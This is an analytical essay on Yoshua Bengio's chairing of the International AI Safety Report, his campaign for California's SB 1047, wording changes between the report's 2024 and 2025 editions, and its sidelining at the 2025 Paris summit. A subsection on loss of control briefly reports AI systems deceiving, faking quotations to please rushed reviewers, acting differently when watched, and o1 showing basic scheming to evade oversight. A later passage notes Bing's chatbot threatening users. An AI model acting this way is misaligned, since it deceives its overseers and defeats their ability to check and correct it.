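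Before training such a model, a company would have had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut down every copy it controlled, and publish a safety plan describing the tests it would run. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests, and add reasonable safeguards. If an unreasonable risk remained, the company could not have released the model. From 2026, it would also have had to hire an independent auditor every year.

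Under SB 1047, California's attorney general could have sued a developer whose violation hurt someone, damaged property or created an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty for a first violation was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model the bill covered, that meant about $10 million and $30 million, plus damages. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, required operators of large computing clusters to check who their customers were, and set up a Board of Frontier Models to approve the detailed regulations. Companies would not have needed a licence or the state's permission to train or release a model.

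### The July essay

Bengio had made a broader case for regulation on 9 July, in his essay on arguments against taking AI safety seriously. He argued against waiting until human-level AI exists to regulate it, as some people preferred, because nobody knows when it will arrive, and laws, regulators and treaties take years or decades to set up. In response to the objection that the technology changes too fast for regulation to work, he suggested giving a regulator broad principles to apply, as the US Federal Aviation Administration has, and letting nonprofit organisations compete to design the best safety tests. He said governments could also force AI companies to put independent scientists and civil society representatives on their boards.

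He also answered the comparison with Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite loss justifies precautions no matter how unlikely it is. He wrote that in a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of AI causing harm on the scale of extinction. He did not think 5% was tiny, and he pointed out that many lesser disasters would also be worth preventing. He accepted that policy could not be based on such a poll alone.

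Bengio's reply on treaties concerns the report he chaired. A treaty needs a common interest among its signatories and a way to check that they comply. He discussed checking compliance with advanced chips that would run only code approved by an authority the parties had chosen together. Governments would see a common interest only if they could "truly understand the risks", and he expected syntheses such as "the report" to help. He was publicly describing the assessment as useful for reaching an agreement he wanted. This does not prove that he shaped the text for that purpose, since any scientist might hope that ministers who read the evidence will come to share their view. But a government that opposed a treaty would have had good reason to read the next edition more suspiciously.

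He was also careless about what governments had agreed. He said the consensus of the Bletchley and Seoul summits was to invest enough in "AI safety, regulation and treaties". Governments had not agreed to negotiate a treaty at either summit, and the British host of the Bletchley summit had promised not to rush to regulate.

### The letter, the article and the amendments

In August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called SB 1047 "the bare minimum for effective regulation" in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, addressed to Governor Gavin Newsom and the leaders of both houses. The other two signatories were Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, and Stuart Russell, one of Bengio's senior advisers on the report. The four professors stressed that the bill included neither licences nor strict liability, under which a company would have had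 to pay for a catastrophe even if it had been careful. Bengio had asked the US Senate for licences a year earlier, so he was backing much less than he wanted.

The four professors admitted that the nature and timing of the risks were uncertain. But they were confident that the risks were "probable and significant enough" to require safety testing, and saw a real possibility that some would emerge within years. In May Bengio had approved an executive summary that described the likelihood of AI-enabled attacks and loss of control as debated among researchers. The two statements are compatible if the professors meant that even a small chance of disaster justifies testing, but a busy legislator could easily have thought they were calling a catastrophe probable.

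Eight days later, in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, Bengio (2024) answered Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had criticised the bill in Fortune. Li and others worried about the bill's effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and alter. Bengio replied that the bill would require developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. He called himself a lifelong supporter of open source but thought it could do harm, citing a model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child pornography. Its developer's terms of use forbade this, but nobody could recall the model. He wanted a democratic process, rather than the most reckless company, to decide when the risks of releasing a much more capable model were too high.

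His argument was weaker on self-regulation. He praised the bill for relying on companies to assess their own risks, then wrote in the next paragraph that "we cannot let corporations grade their own homework". He did not mention the bill's requirement for outside audits, which would have been a better answer.

Legislators weakened the bill while Bengio was defending it. The June version would have required developers to provide "reasonable assurance" that a model posed no unreasonable risk, under the supervision of a new state division. The final text required "reasonable care" instead and did not create the division. The August letter had warned that removing the bill's basic measures would be "a historic mistake", but Bengio wrote in Fortune that he hoped "key amendments" would address some of the industry's concerns. He signed another letter supporting the bill in early September, after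 the changes.

That letter, the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics*, had more than 70 signatories by the end of the month. They said they had differing views about the bill and about the risks. One signatory was Gary Marcus. The interim report had cited his doubts about current AI to balance warnings like Bengio's. People could therefore support SB 1047 without sharing Bengio's expectations about AI, so his support was less extreme than the bill's opponents suggested.

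Bengio was an issue advocate here, in Pielke's sense. "Policy entrepreneur" fits Wiener better, because the senator had the proposal and steered it through the legislature. Bengio contributed his reputation and some of his time. According to a note under the Fortune article, Wiener's office had "facilitated" it, but the note did not specify whether this meant finding a publisher or something more. The office cited the article in *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, its press release on the final vote at the end of August, and told reporters that Bengio had published it "today", although it had appeared two weeks earlier.

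### Professor, laureate or chair

Bengio signed the August letter as a professor at the Université de Montréal and a Turing Award winner. Fortune and the academics' letter also gave his post as scientific director of Mila. TIME broke the news of the August letter and quoted an email from him about companies' "race for market share". It introduced him as a Turing Award winner and one of the "godfathers of AI", a nickname Wiener's office also used. After the veto, the sponsors offered reporters interviews with him in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024), again describing him as a professor and prizewinner. None of these texts mentions that he chaired the report.

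Hinton had won the same prize as Bengio and held much the same opinions, but he did not chair the report. Journalists and campaigners still described the two men in almost identical terms and gave them equal prominence. If chairing the report had added to Bengio's influence in Sacramento, someone would probably have mentioned it.

The July essay is the exception. Bengio introduced himself in its first paragraph as chair of the report, with its panel from 30 countries, and cited "the report" at least seven more times. Some of these references were careful, such as the one about disagreement over loss of control. But he did not say that the essay's views on regulation and treaties were his own and not the group's, so a reader could have thought that the panel's experts endorsed the whole argument.

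In later years, Bengio was no more consistent about mentioning his role as chair. It did not appear when he endorsed two more California bills, SB 53 in a press release from Encode and SB 813 in a joint letter with Hinton and colleagues. But he did list it on the first page of his slides for a California Assembly committee, directly beneath their title, *Frontier AI Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. That title is a much firmer conclusion than anything in the interim report.

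### The opponents and the veto

Li and Yann LeCun were the best-known scientists against SB 1047. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that set up a website to campaign against the bill, had invested in Li's new company, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was likely to train models above the bill's threshold. These business interests are a reason to check their arguments, which had some merit.

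NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), signed by a coalition, objected that the bill "regulates model development instead of misuse". On this view, the law should punish the person who uses a model to attack a power grid, not the company that built the model. The academics agreed that the attacker was responsible, but they thought the developer should share the cost of the damage if it had failed to take reasonable care, because otherwise the victims would bear it.

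Other opponents feared the bill would hurt California's economy. Eight Democratic members of Congress, including Ro Khanna and Zoe Lofgren, warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere or stop releasing models in the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024). The August letter pointed out that the bill applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, and argued that large companies would hardly abandon the world's fifth-largest economy to avoid safety tests. In its *U S Chamber of Commerce Newsom Letter SB 1047* (2024), the US Chamber of Commerce called the requirements premature and said they would duplicate federal work. Bengio also preferred federal rules, but he thought Congress was too gridlocked to pass any.

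None of these critics seems to have mentioned Bengio's chairmanship, either to accuse him of a conflict of interest or to question the report. An opponent could have argued that the bill was premature by quoting Bengio's own interim report, which had found no strong evidence that current AI could help people make biological weapons. Perhaps the critics did not know about the report, or saw no advantage in citing a document that took extreme risks seriously.

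The state Senate first passed the bill by 32 votes to 1. After a summer of lobbying, the final Senate vote was 29 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected to a threshold based on cost and computing power. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous and that the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a company was using its model for something risky or for "the most basic functions".

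Newsom wanted any law to rest on "empirical evidence and science" and on an analysis of where AI capabilities were heading. The interim report has a chapter on that subject, but Newsom instead cited the US AI Safety Institute and work by his own agencies. He then asked a group of experts to help design "workable guardrails". TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* names only Li from that group. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to imply that the bill lacked an empirical basis.

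Bengio kept the report out of his campaign for SB 1047, so it had no visible influence on the governor's decision, even though the bill addressed risks the report covered. Using it might not have helped him, because a governor looking for reasons to wait would have found many in its account of how much experts disagree.

### Whether the chair was free to campaign

A defence of Bengio's campaigning depends on four premises: that he campaigned separately from his role as chair, that people could see he held both roles, that the report expressed a group's findings rather than his own, and that no rule barred him from campaigning.

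Bengio's campaigning broke no rule, since the British government's principles covered only the report, but other bodies are stricter. SB 1047 would have barred members of the Board of Frontier Models from any action "incompatible with the member's duties", paid or unpaid, and from taking instructions from anyone. Tighter rules made sense for the board because it would have had power over companies, which the report's Chair did not. Still, the bill Bengio supported would have required more independence from California's overseers than Britain required from him.

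The claim that Bengio acted in a separate capacity holds up well for SB 1047. He left off his title as chair, and the academics' letter stated that everyone had signed "in their personal capacities". But he was a Montreal professor with no constituency in California. People there listened to him because he was an expert on AI risk, and Britain had made him chair for much the same reason. He used the same expertise in both roles, and in his campaigning he applied it to the same dangers that the report's writers were assessing.

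The defence is weakest on disclosure. By not mentioning that he chaired the report, Bengio avoided using the position to support his cause, but he also withheld a fact that readers might have wanted when weighing his opinion. Fortune's readers learned that a senator's office had helped with the article, but not that its writer was leading an official assessment of the same risks. He could have solved both problems with one sentence saying that he chaired the report, that it made no recommendations and that he was speaking for himself. Pillay later included a similar note in an interview for Transformer, saying that Bengio was speaking as an AI researcher and "not in his role as chair of the report".

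Many people contributed to the report, but Bengio had the final say on its wording, so the number of contributors is weak evidence that it was independent of his views. The interim report's content is better evidence, because it mostly makes more cautious claims than he did. In August 2024 that was a good reason to trust him with the next edition, but it could not show how he would use his powers as chair after a summer of public argument with people who thought the risks were exaggerated.

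The opposing argument is that Bengio's campaigning could reduce trust in the report even if the text was unbiased. Few ministers will check hundreds of references, so they judge a report partly by who is in charge of it. Hemmadi had called the interim report "Bengio's" in a headline, and anyone who thought of it that way might trust it less after seeing him campaign for a bill they opposed. That loss of trust would affect all the contributors, including those who disagreed with him about regulation and had never agreed to support SB 1047.

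Bengio's alarm about AI was public before Britain appointed him, so his defenders can fairly say that the campaign revealed little new about it. But his support for a specific bill was new, and it set him against members of Congress, business groups and investors whom he might one day need the report to persuade. To protect the report, he could have kept arguing for regulation in general and left individual bills to Hinton and Russell. The campaign would have lost one famous signature, on a letter that another Turing Award winner also signed.

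Bengio's campaigning did not damage the report in 2024, though it could have. Opponents of SB 1047 attacked the bill, not the report, and there is no sign that any government nominee complained about his part in the campaign.

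## The full report of January 2025

Bengio spent much of 2024 preparing the first full edition of the report, including the months when he campaigned for SB 1047. The writers considered evidence published before 5 December, and the British government released the report on 29 January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The main text had grown from about 80 pages to more than 200. Several sentences on the subjects Bengio cared about most had changed to be closer to his views, and new evidence explains only some of those changes.

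### Authors and reviewers

Bengio credited 96 experts, including himself, with the 2025 report, about twenty more than had worked on the interim report. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, nominated a member of the Expert Advisory Panel for the first time, bringing the Panel to 33. The number of writers rose from 16 to 29 and the number of senior advisers from 26 to 32. Bengio appointed both groups, so his appointees now outnumbered the nominees by almost two to one. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) wrongly says that governments and international bodies nominated all 96 experts, when they nominated only about a third.

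The new appointees did not all share Bengio's views. Geoffrey Hinton became a senior adviser, so three of the four professors who had signed the August letter for SB 1047 were now working on the report. Another new adviser, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu, had forecast that AI would add only modestly to productivity over the following decade. Sayash Kapoor of Princeton joined the Writing Group, so he could draft text, which Hinton as an adviser could not. Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan had written *AI Snake Oil*, a book about exaggerated claims for AI.

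Bengio had kept companies out of the interim report but let them comment on the full one. Fourteen companies reviewed the text, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Chinese developer Zhipu, as did nineteen organisations listed as civil society. OpenAI is not listed as a reviewer. The UK government denied that industry had influenced the content, but said that the Chair and writers had included reviewers' feedback "where needed". Nobody published the comments, so outsiders cannot tell how they changed the report.

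### New evidence and new subjects

The evidence changed most on weapons, where it moved toward Bengio's warnings. In May 2024, the writers had found no strong evidence that current AI could help people make biological weapons. By December, they could cite experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making such weapons than experts with internet access did. One company had raised its rating of its best model's biological risk from "low" to "medium". Bengio and the writers added that building such a weapon would still require substantial resources and expertise, and that much of the relevant research was classified.

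He also kept the promises in his 2024 Chair's note. The section on the environment grew from about one page to eleven, and the section on the gap between countries that develop AI and those that don't grew to four. Most sections on particular risks now identified gaps in the evidence and difficulties for policymakers. The 2025 report listed impact assessments among the available methods and mentioned that EU law requires them for high-risk systems, which partly answered Ciarán Seoighe's complaint about human rights.

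A new section covers open-weight models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who downloads them can run and alter the model. Researchers can look for flaws, and speakers of a minority language can train the model further on their own texts. But users can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot recall the copies. According to the report, Llama 3.1, one of the most advanced open-weight models, fits on a USB stick.

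The International AI Safety Report recommends no policy on releasing model weights, but it describes broad agreement that people should judge the danger of a release by its "marginal risk", the extra risk compared with closed models or existing technology. In one early study, people with internet access found information on biological weapons about as often without a chatbot as with one, so the marginal risk was small. The open release of image generators led to a significant increase in sexual images of children and of adults who had not consented. The report also warns that many small increases in risk could add up to an unacceptable total, so somebody must first decide how much risk to tolerate.

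Five months before the report, Bengio had used two of the same facts in his Fortune article to argue for SB 1047: the images of children and the fact that a model cannot be recalled. The report presents them alongside the benefits of openness and concludes that governments will reach different answers depending on their priorities. This is honest brokering in Pielke's sense.

### Loss of control in the two editions

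The section on loss of control grew from three pages to about ten. The pages on risks as a whole grew from 27 to about 95, so the section's share of them stayed at roughly a tenth, though the wording changed.

| | Interim report, May 2024 | 2025 report |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | Experts consider it implausible, likely, or a "low-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it is severe | Experts consider it implausible, likely, or a "modest-likelihood" risk that deserves attention because it is severe |
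| Timing | Experts debate whether sufficiently capable agents will arrive "in the medium-term" | Experts disagree about "the next several years"; the necessary abilities are unlikely by then unless progress is extremely rapid |
| Disagreement | "Highly contentious", with no agreed method for settling it | "Particularly contested", but research "is gradually advancing these debates" |
| Worst outcome | Not necessarily catastrophic; some researchers have explored catastrophic scenarios | Not necessarily catastrophic; some experts "give credence" to human extinction |
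| Preparation | "Unclear" whether it would take many years | If the risk is substantial, it "will require substantial advance work" |

The change from "low" to "modest" is the hardest to justify. Both words describe what a group of experts believes, and the report cites no survey showing that the group had changed its mind. The executive summary also presents all three opinions as views about the next several years. A minister who read it literally would conclude that some experts think people will probably lose control of AI within that time. In 2024 the same opinion had no timeframe.

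Bengio and the writers also changed how they treated the 2023 statement on extinction. In 2024 they had noted that it did not explicitly refer to loss of control. In 2025 they dropped that qualification and wrote that loss of control was among the concerns that led people to sign. They also described the signatories as including "pioneers of the field" and the heads of three AI companies. The passage still does not mention that two of those pioneers, Bengio and Hinton, worked on the report.

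The writers removed from the section two outdated sceptical papers that the interim report had cited, and did not replace them with newer ones. The 2025 section repeatedly mentions experts who find loss of control implausible but never cites one.

In other ways the section is more careful than its predecessor. Its first line calls the scenarios "hypothetical", while the interim report had called them "potential". It also sets out two conditions for the danger. An AI system would need abilities that could defeat human oversight, and it would have to use them, either because somebody told it to or because its training had gone wrong. The section lists ten such abilities, including deception, persuasion, hacking and making copies of itself. It reports that experts agree no existing system is capable enough to pose a meaningful risk.

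Training can go wrong when people reward the wrong thing. In one experiment, people had too little time to check an AI system's summaries properly, and the system learned to write more convincing summaries with fake quotations. Training can also teach the wrong lesson even when the feedback is correct. The International AI Safety Report compares this to scolding a dog for jumping on the sofa, after which the dog may learn to stay off only when its owner is at home. An AI system that could tell when people were watching might do much the same, but the report found that the evidence had "not yet shed much light" on how likely this is.

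The full report included some new results. Before releasing its o1 models in 2024, OpenAI tested them for all ten abilities or paid others to do so. One outside group found that o1 had the basic abilities needed for simple "scheming", meaning it could find ways to reach a goal by evading oversight. The report called the year's advances "modest". It was also blunter than before about the mathematical arguments for the risk, saying that some key models "wrongly assume" that every way of generalising from training is equally likely.

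So the reasoning became more cautious, while the lines a minister would read became more alarming. The tests of o1 justify greater concern about what AI systems can do, but they do not explain why sceptical sources disappeared or why "low" became "modest". These changes all bring the report closer to Bengio's published opinions. They are small, and any of the writers could have proposed them, but Bengio had the final decision on the wording. The changes are the clearest sign in either edition of the framing a policy entrepreneur would attempt.

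### The evidence dilemma

The best-known idea in the 2025 report is the "evidence dilemma". AI sometimes improves so suddenly that governments have to decide what to do before researchers have much evidence. Early measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society unprepared, or even make it too late to reduce the risk. The report's example is cheating by students, which went from negligible to widespread within a year of the arrival of capable chatbots.

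Suppose a government is deciding whether companies must test new models for help with biological weapons before releasing them, and it does not know whether any model will provide such help. If it requires the tests and no model ever does, the companies will have wasted time and money. If it waits and the next model does, a later rule cannot take back what people have already learned.

This is a fair description of the problem. People can err in both directions, and the report does not tell governments which error to prefer. Its section on loss of control also reminds policymakers to consider the cost of preparing and the possibility that the danger will never materialise.

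But the report describes the two errors unequally. It says that a measure taken early might be useless, while waiting might leave society defenceless. Its statement of the dilemma omits the harm an early rule could do, for instance by delaying a useful medical system or protecting large companies from smaller rivals. Governor Newsom had raised another such harm, a false sense of security, when he vetoed SB 1047. The report's agreed scope adds to the imbalance. It excluded AI's benefits, so the report could not estimate what a country would lose by being too careful.

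The report mentions two kinds of risk management that may ease the dilemma, and these also resemble Bengio's own proposals. Some frameworks trigger precautions when new evidence of danger appears, and others require developers to provide evidence of safety before release. Bengio and his co-authors had recommended both in *Science* the previous May. A sceptic could accept the triggers, since they delay action until there is evidence. But requiring evidence of safety puts the burden of proof on developers, and much of the disagreement is about whether to do that.

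The framing therefore favours precaution, though more mildly than Bengio did in his own slides. He left the dilemma open in the 2025 report, but in the slides he wrote that "uncertainty means we need the precautionary principle".

Bengio was less careful in the report's conclusion. The 2025 version drops the interim report's appeal to the precautionary principle but keeps the "urgent need" that followed from it, and calls for work toward "international agreement" instead of consensus. A reader who rejected the principle in 2024 could at least see where she disagreed with the writers, but the 2025 version presents the urgent need as a fact. "Agreement" might mean agreement about the science, but it could also mean a treaty, which he had wanted since 2023.

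### How much evidence is enough

Stephen Casper of MIT helped write both editions. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) attacked the idea that governments should wait for strong evidence before regulating AI. Its target was a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen others, not the report. They had argued that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt policies that are hard to reverse. Seven of those seventeen, including Narayanan, Yejin Choi and Dawn Song, also worked on the 2025 report. The dispute therefore divided Bengio's contributors, although Casper and his co-authors thanked Bommasani and Song for discussing it with them.

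They argued that the available evidence is biased, so a government that relies on it will overlook certain risks. Companies disclose only what suits them. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never publicly explained what had caused it. Some harms are also much harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily train a model not to insult an ethnic group, but the model may keep subtler prejudices that few tests detect. And a clean record can mislead people about rare disasters, as the space shuttle Challenger's nine successful launches did before the tenth killed its crew.

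Casper and colleagues also compared calls for more evidence with the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' campaigns to delay regulation. They accused five of Bommasani's co-authors of failing to disclose ties to companies that AI laws might affect. Two of the five, Percy Liang and Gaël Varoquaux, were senior advisers on the International AI Safety Report, which lists only their affiliations with Stanford University and the French research institute Inria. Disclosure matters, but neither such ties nor the comparison with tobacco shows that Bommasani's argument about evidence is wrong.

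Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish two kinds of rule. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with AI, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by making them register large models, assess risks, report accidents or let outsiders carry out tests. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a reason to postpone a ban, but they think it is a reason to hurry with process rules, because those rules produce the missing evidence. They list fifteen such measures, and by their count Britain had fully adopted only one, a government institute for studying AI.

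This weakens the evidence dilemma, which treats all early action alike. A reporting rule lets the government learn of a danger in time, and if the rule turns out to be unnecessary, companies have only filled in some forms. The report could have explained the difference without recommending either kind of rule. However, Casper and colleagues call the risk of extra paperwork "practically negligible" without measuring it, and outside testing of a large model costs much more than filling in a form. Several of their measures, such as registration, audits and whistleblower protection, were also on Bengio's list in Science, which Krueger had helped to write.

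People who want a higher standard of evidence complain, conversely, that official assessments give speculative risks too much space. Casper and colleagues quote several of them. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that discussion of AI's marginal risks still rested largely on "research questions and hypotheticals". In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that nobody can meaningfully estimate the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI, because there is no past data to check the estimate against. If they are right, a minister learns nothing from a phrase like "modest-likelihood", and printing it in an official report makes a guess look like a finding.

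The objection is strong against that phrase but weaker against the whole report. The report spends about ten pages on loss of control, fewer than on the environment, and its key findings list fraud, fake sexual images, bias and privacy before any future danger. Leaving out a risk because nobody can measure it would also require a judgement, that the risk is small enough to ignore. It would have been better for the report to say how many experts hold each opinion, or to admit that nobody had counted.

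### The Chair's note on o3

In December 2024, after the writers had finished, OpenAI announced test results for a new model, o3. Bengio responded with a two-page Chair's note. Unlike the interim report's note, this one appeared before the key findings, and footnotes in the findings and the executive summary referred readers back to it.

The note reports that o3 did significantly better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming, abstract reasoning and scientific reasoning. On some of these tests it beat many, though not all, human experts. It also made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought was out of reach. These were early results that OpenAI had chosen to share about a model it had not released. In its section on loss of control, the report warns that commercial incentives may bias what companies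 find out about their own systems, but Bengio did not repeat that warning in the note.

From these results he inferred that progress "may remain high or even accelerate". He based this on inference scaling, which means giving a trained model more computing power for each problem so that it can write out more steps or improve its first answer. This is expensive, but the Chinese company DeepSeek had just shown with its R1 model that developers could reduce the cost. Bengio thought the trend could have "profound implications" for AI risks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons, job losses and loss of control. He also thought o3's abilities could help people defend themselves. He did not discuss in the note whether progress might slow down again.

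Bengio acknowledged that there was no public information about how o3 would perform outside tests, particularly on open-ended tasks, and no evidence of its effects on the world. Nothing confirmed or ruled out major new dangers. He asked readers to remember that AI had improved since the writers assessed the risks, and called for urgent research over "the coming weeks and months", but not for new laws.

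Bengio does not explain why he issued the note alone, but the dates suggest that time was short. The Panel and the senior advisers had commented on drafts written before the announcement, and consulting more than ninety people again in the few weeks before publication would have been difficult. A note in his own name committed nobody else to his interpretation of a company's results. The rules gave him the final decision on the wording of the findings, but he left them unchanged, so readers could see which claims were his.

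The placement weakens that separation, because a minister who began at the front would have read Bengio's view of the pace of progress before the group's. The footnotes also suggested revising the group's findings in light of his. He had a good reason to include the note, since a January report that didn't mention o3 would have looked out of date. But no other contributor had space for such a note, and someone who expected progress to slow might have written a different one from the same results.

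Later models confirmed his main claim. In 2025, leading systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions and outperformed PhD-level experts on science tests, according to PR Newswire's press release for the next edition, *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). Three developers added safeguards to new models that year because their own tests could not rule out that the models could help with biological weapons. Bengio told Pillay in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". His caution about performance outside tests was also sensible. BetaKit's *Bengio-led AI safety report warns of growing risks amid rapid capability gains* reported that models in early 2026 still had trouble counting objects in pictures and recovering from simple errors in a task.

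### What Bengio told the press

Bengio's official quotation for the launch was blander than his note. In Mila's statement, he said that AI's abilities had increased rapidly and held great potential, and that governments must carefully manage the "significant risks". He did not mention o3 or extinction. In the note he had asked researchers for more evidence, while here he told governments to act, in general, uncontroversial terms. Carrier Management (2025) reported that he described the report to the Associated Press as a "synthesis" of existing research. The UK government (2025) announced the same day that he would stay on as Chair for the rest of the year.

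Reporters made the findings sound more dramatic. The Associated Press story, which WSLS ran as *General purpose AI could lead to array of new risks* (2025), began with job losses, terrorism and AI "running amok", although the report had put existing harms first. Research Money's *AI systems are getting better as autonomous AI agents* (2025) was more careful and attributed the remarks about o3 to Bengio himself.

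He sounded more certain on 6 February, when he presented the report at the École normale supérieure in Paris. The Sun's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* quotes him as saying that "proof is steadily appearing" of further risks such as biological attacks and cyberattacks. The report itself said that evidence "is gradually emerging" and that experts interpret it differently. The difference may come from translation, because the French word "preuve" can mean proof or evidence. The article's headline attributes the warning about losing control to the report, although the text attributes that fear to Bengio. Free Malaysia Today's *International report warns against loss of control over AI* (2025) ran the same story with a caption claiming that the report had "pushed for tighter regulations", which its writers had no power to do.

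## The reception in Paris, February 2025

Clara Chappaz, France's minister for AI, and Peter Kyle, Britain's science secretary, wrote a joint foreword to Bengio's 2025 report. They said the report laid the foundation for "important discussions" at the AI Action Summit, which France and India were to co-chair in Paris on 10 and 11 February, and that their countries looked forward to continuing the discussion there. But neither the hosts' press kit nor the summit's final statement mentions the report.

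Kyle had worded his letter to Parliament more cautiously. On 29 January, he sent a copy of the report to Chi Onwurah, chair of the House of Commons science committee (Kyle, 2025). He wrote that the interim report had come out "for discussion at" the Seoul summit, but that this one was coming out "in advance of" the French summit. The change in wording was accurate, though it may have been accidental.

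### Where the report appeared

After the interim report, Bengio had written that the final version would be presented at the Paris summit. Two days after the report was published, *Context and Agenda for the 2025 AI Action Summit* (Bello, 2025), a briefing for the Future of Life Institute, still listed it among the summit's expected results.

The hosts' *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit* divides the summit's work into five tracks: innovation and culture, the future of work, trust in AI, public-interest AI and global governance. Safety came under trust in AI. The press kit's section on that track says the Bletchley summit started an effort, presumably the report, to reach "a solid scientific consensus", and that it is now time for technical solutions and common standards. The French organisers were treating the science as a first step that others had already taken, but Bengio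 and his colleagues had just written in their report that they "continue to disagree" on several major questions.

The organisers set aside 6 and 7 February, before the main summit, for a scientific conference outside Paris. The French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) outlines the week in the same way and also does not mention the report.

Bengio presented the report at least twice, first on 6 February at the École normale supérieure, where he also called for heavier international regulation, according to a news agency story that the Kenyan newspaper The Standard (2025) ran as *International report warns against loss of control over AI*. He said he was most scared by the possibility that "humanity could disappear within 10 years". The report makes no such forecast. At the Helsinki conference the previous June, Bengio had put the report's conclusions and his own under separate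 headings. The story does not mention a similar distinction in Paris, and its readers would have had trouble telling the 96 experts' warnings from Bengio's own.

Bengio gave his second presentation on the evening of 11 February, the last day of the summit, at a side event organised by the French think tank Renaissance Numérique with Microsoft and others. The programme, *AI Evaluation and Learning from High Stakes Industries and Technologies*, listed him for ten minutes, after a ten-minute slot for a former French prime minister and before an hour-long panel. Renaissance Numérique (2025) later credited the report's release to Britain's AI Safety Institute, which hosted the Secretariat but did not write the text.

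McDermid (2025), in *AI Action Summit shows safe AI is a global problem*, also describes a presentation by Bengio but does not name the venue. McDermid, one of the report's senior advisers, recalls that the discussion moved on to cybersecurity and the concentration of power in a few organisations. People generally agreed that reducing the risks would take policy as well as engineering, and that effective regulation could help innovation.

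Three commentators complained that the summit had sidelined the report. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, an essay for the British defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh says the organisers relegated discussion of the report to "a back room". Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit* uses the same phrase and says it is literally true. Wildeford, in *Ten Takes on the Paris AI Action Summit*, calls the discussion one of many side events. None of them identifies the room, and all three wanted the summit to do more about extreme risks, but the press kit and the evening slot support their complaint.

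The hosts were more welcoming to some of the people who had worked on the report. McDermid joined a panel on trust and industry commitments at the Grand Palais, the main venue, with a Japanese vice minister and an executive from the AI company Cohere. Alondra Nelson, another senior adviser, spoke at the French president's official residence (Nelson, 2025, *Three Fallacies*).

### The statement

Fifty-eight countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission signed the summit's Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada published. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits as essential to cooperation on AI safety and noted the voluntary promises that companies had made there, but left out the scientific assessment that governments had agreed to at Bletchley. The New Zealand computer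 scientist Knott lists this among the statement's omissions in a set of slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*.

The signatories reaffirmed their commitment to another scientific body, the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which did not exist yet, and said they wanted to avoid duplication between international efforts. A diplomat could have taken this as a hint that the UN panel should eventually replace Bengio's report, although the signatories did not say so.

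The report would have suited the statement's priorities. The signatories wanted to narrow digital divides, avoid market concentration, support jobs and make AI environmentally sustainable, and the report has a section on each. It also has one on open-weight models, and the French hosts were keen to promote open AI. They could have cited the report without mentioning loss of control.

Most governments had probably settled the wording before they arrived. On 5 February, officials in Brussels asked EU members to approve the statement. By the evening of 6 February, the day Bengio spoke at the École normale supérieure, all of them had voted to endorse it (Council of the EU, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025). On 7 February, officials circulated the text again with "a minor update in the title" (Council of the EU, *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the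 Planet*, 2025). Transformer found the final version identical to a draft it had leaked the week before. So nothing Bengio or anyone else said at the summit affected whether the statement mentioned the report.

### What the delegations wanted

President Emmanuel Macron used the summit to attract investment. He announced €109 billion of private money for AI in France, and European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a €200 billion fund for Europe. Macron also promoted French nuclear power for data centres with the slogan "Plug, baby, plug", according to Axios' *"Don't miss out" replaces "doom is nigh" at Paris' AI summit* (2025).

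France's second aim, which it called public-interest AI, was to give countries without large AI companies access to shared data, open models and training. It launched a foundation for this with an initial $400 million. Macron also defended regulation, telling the summit that "we need these rules for AI to move forward" (BBC, *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). His special envoy, Anne Bouverot, dismissed existential risks, the report's most disputed subject, as "science fiction", according to Transformer.

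India co-chaired both the summit and its working group on global governance. Prime Minister Narendra Modi stressed access to AI for poorer countries, which was close to the French position on public-interest AI. India had a nominee on Bengio's Expert Advisory Panel, signed the statement, and was to host the next summit.

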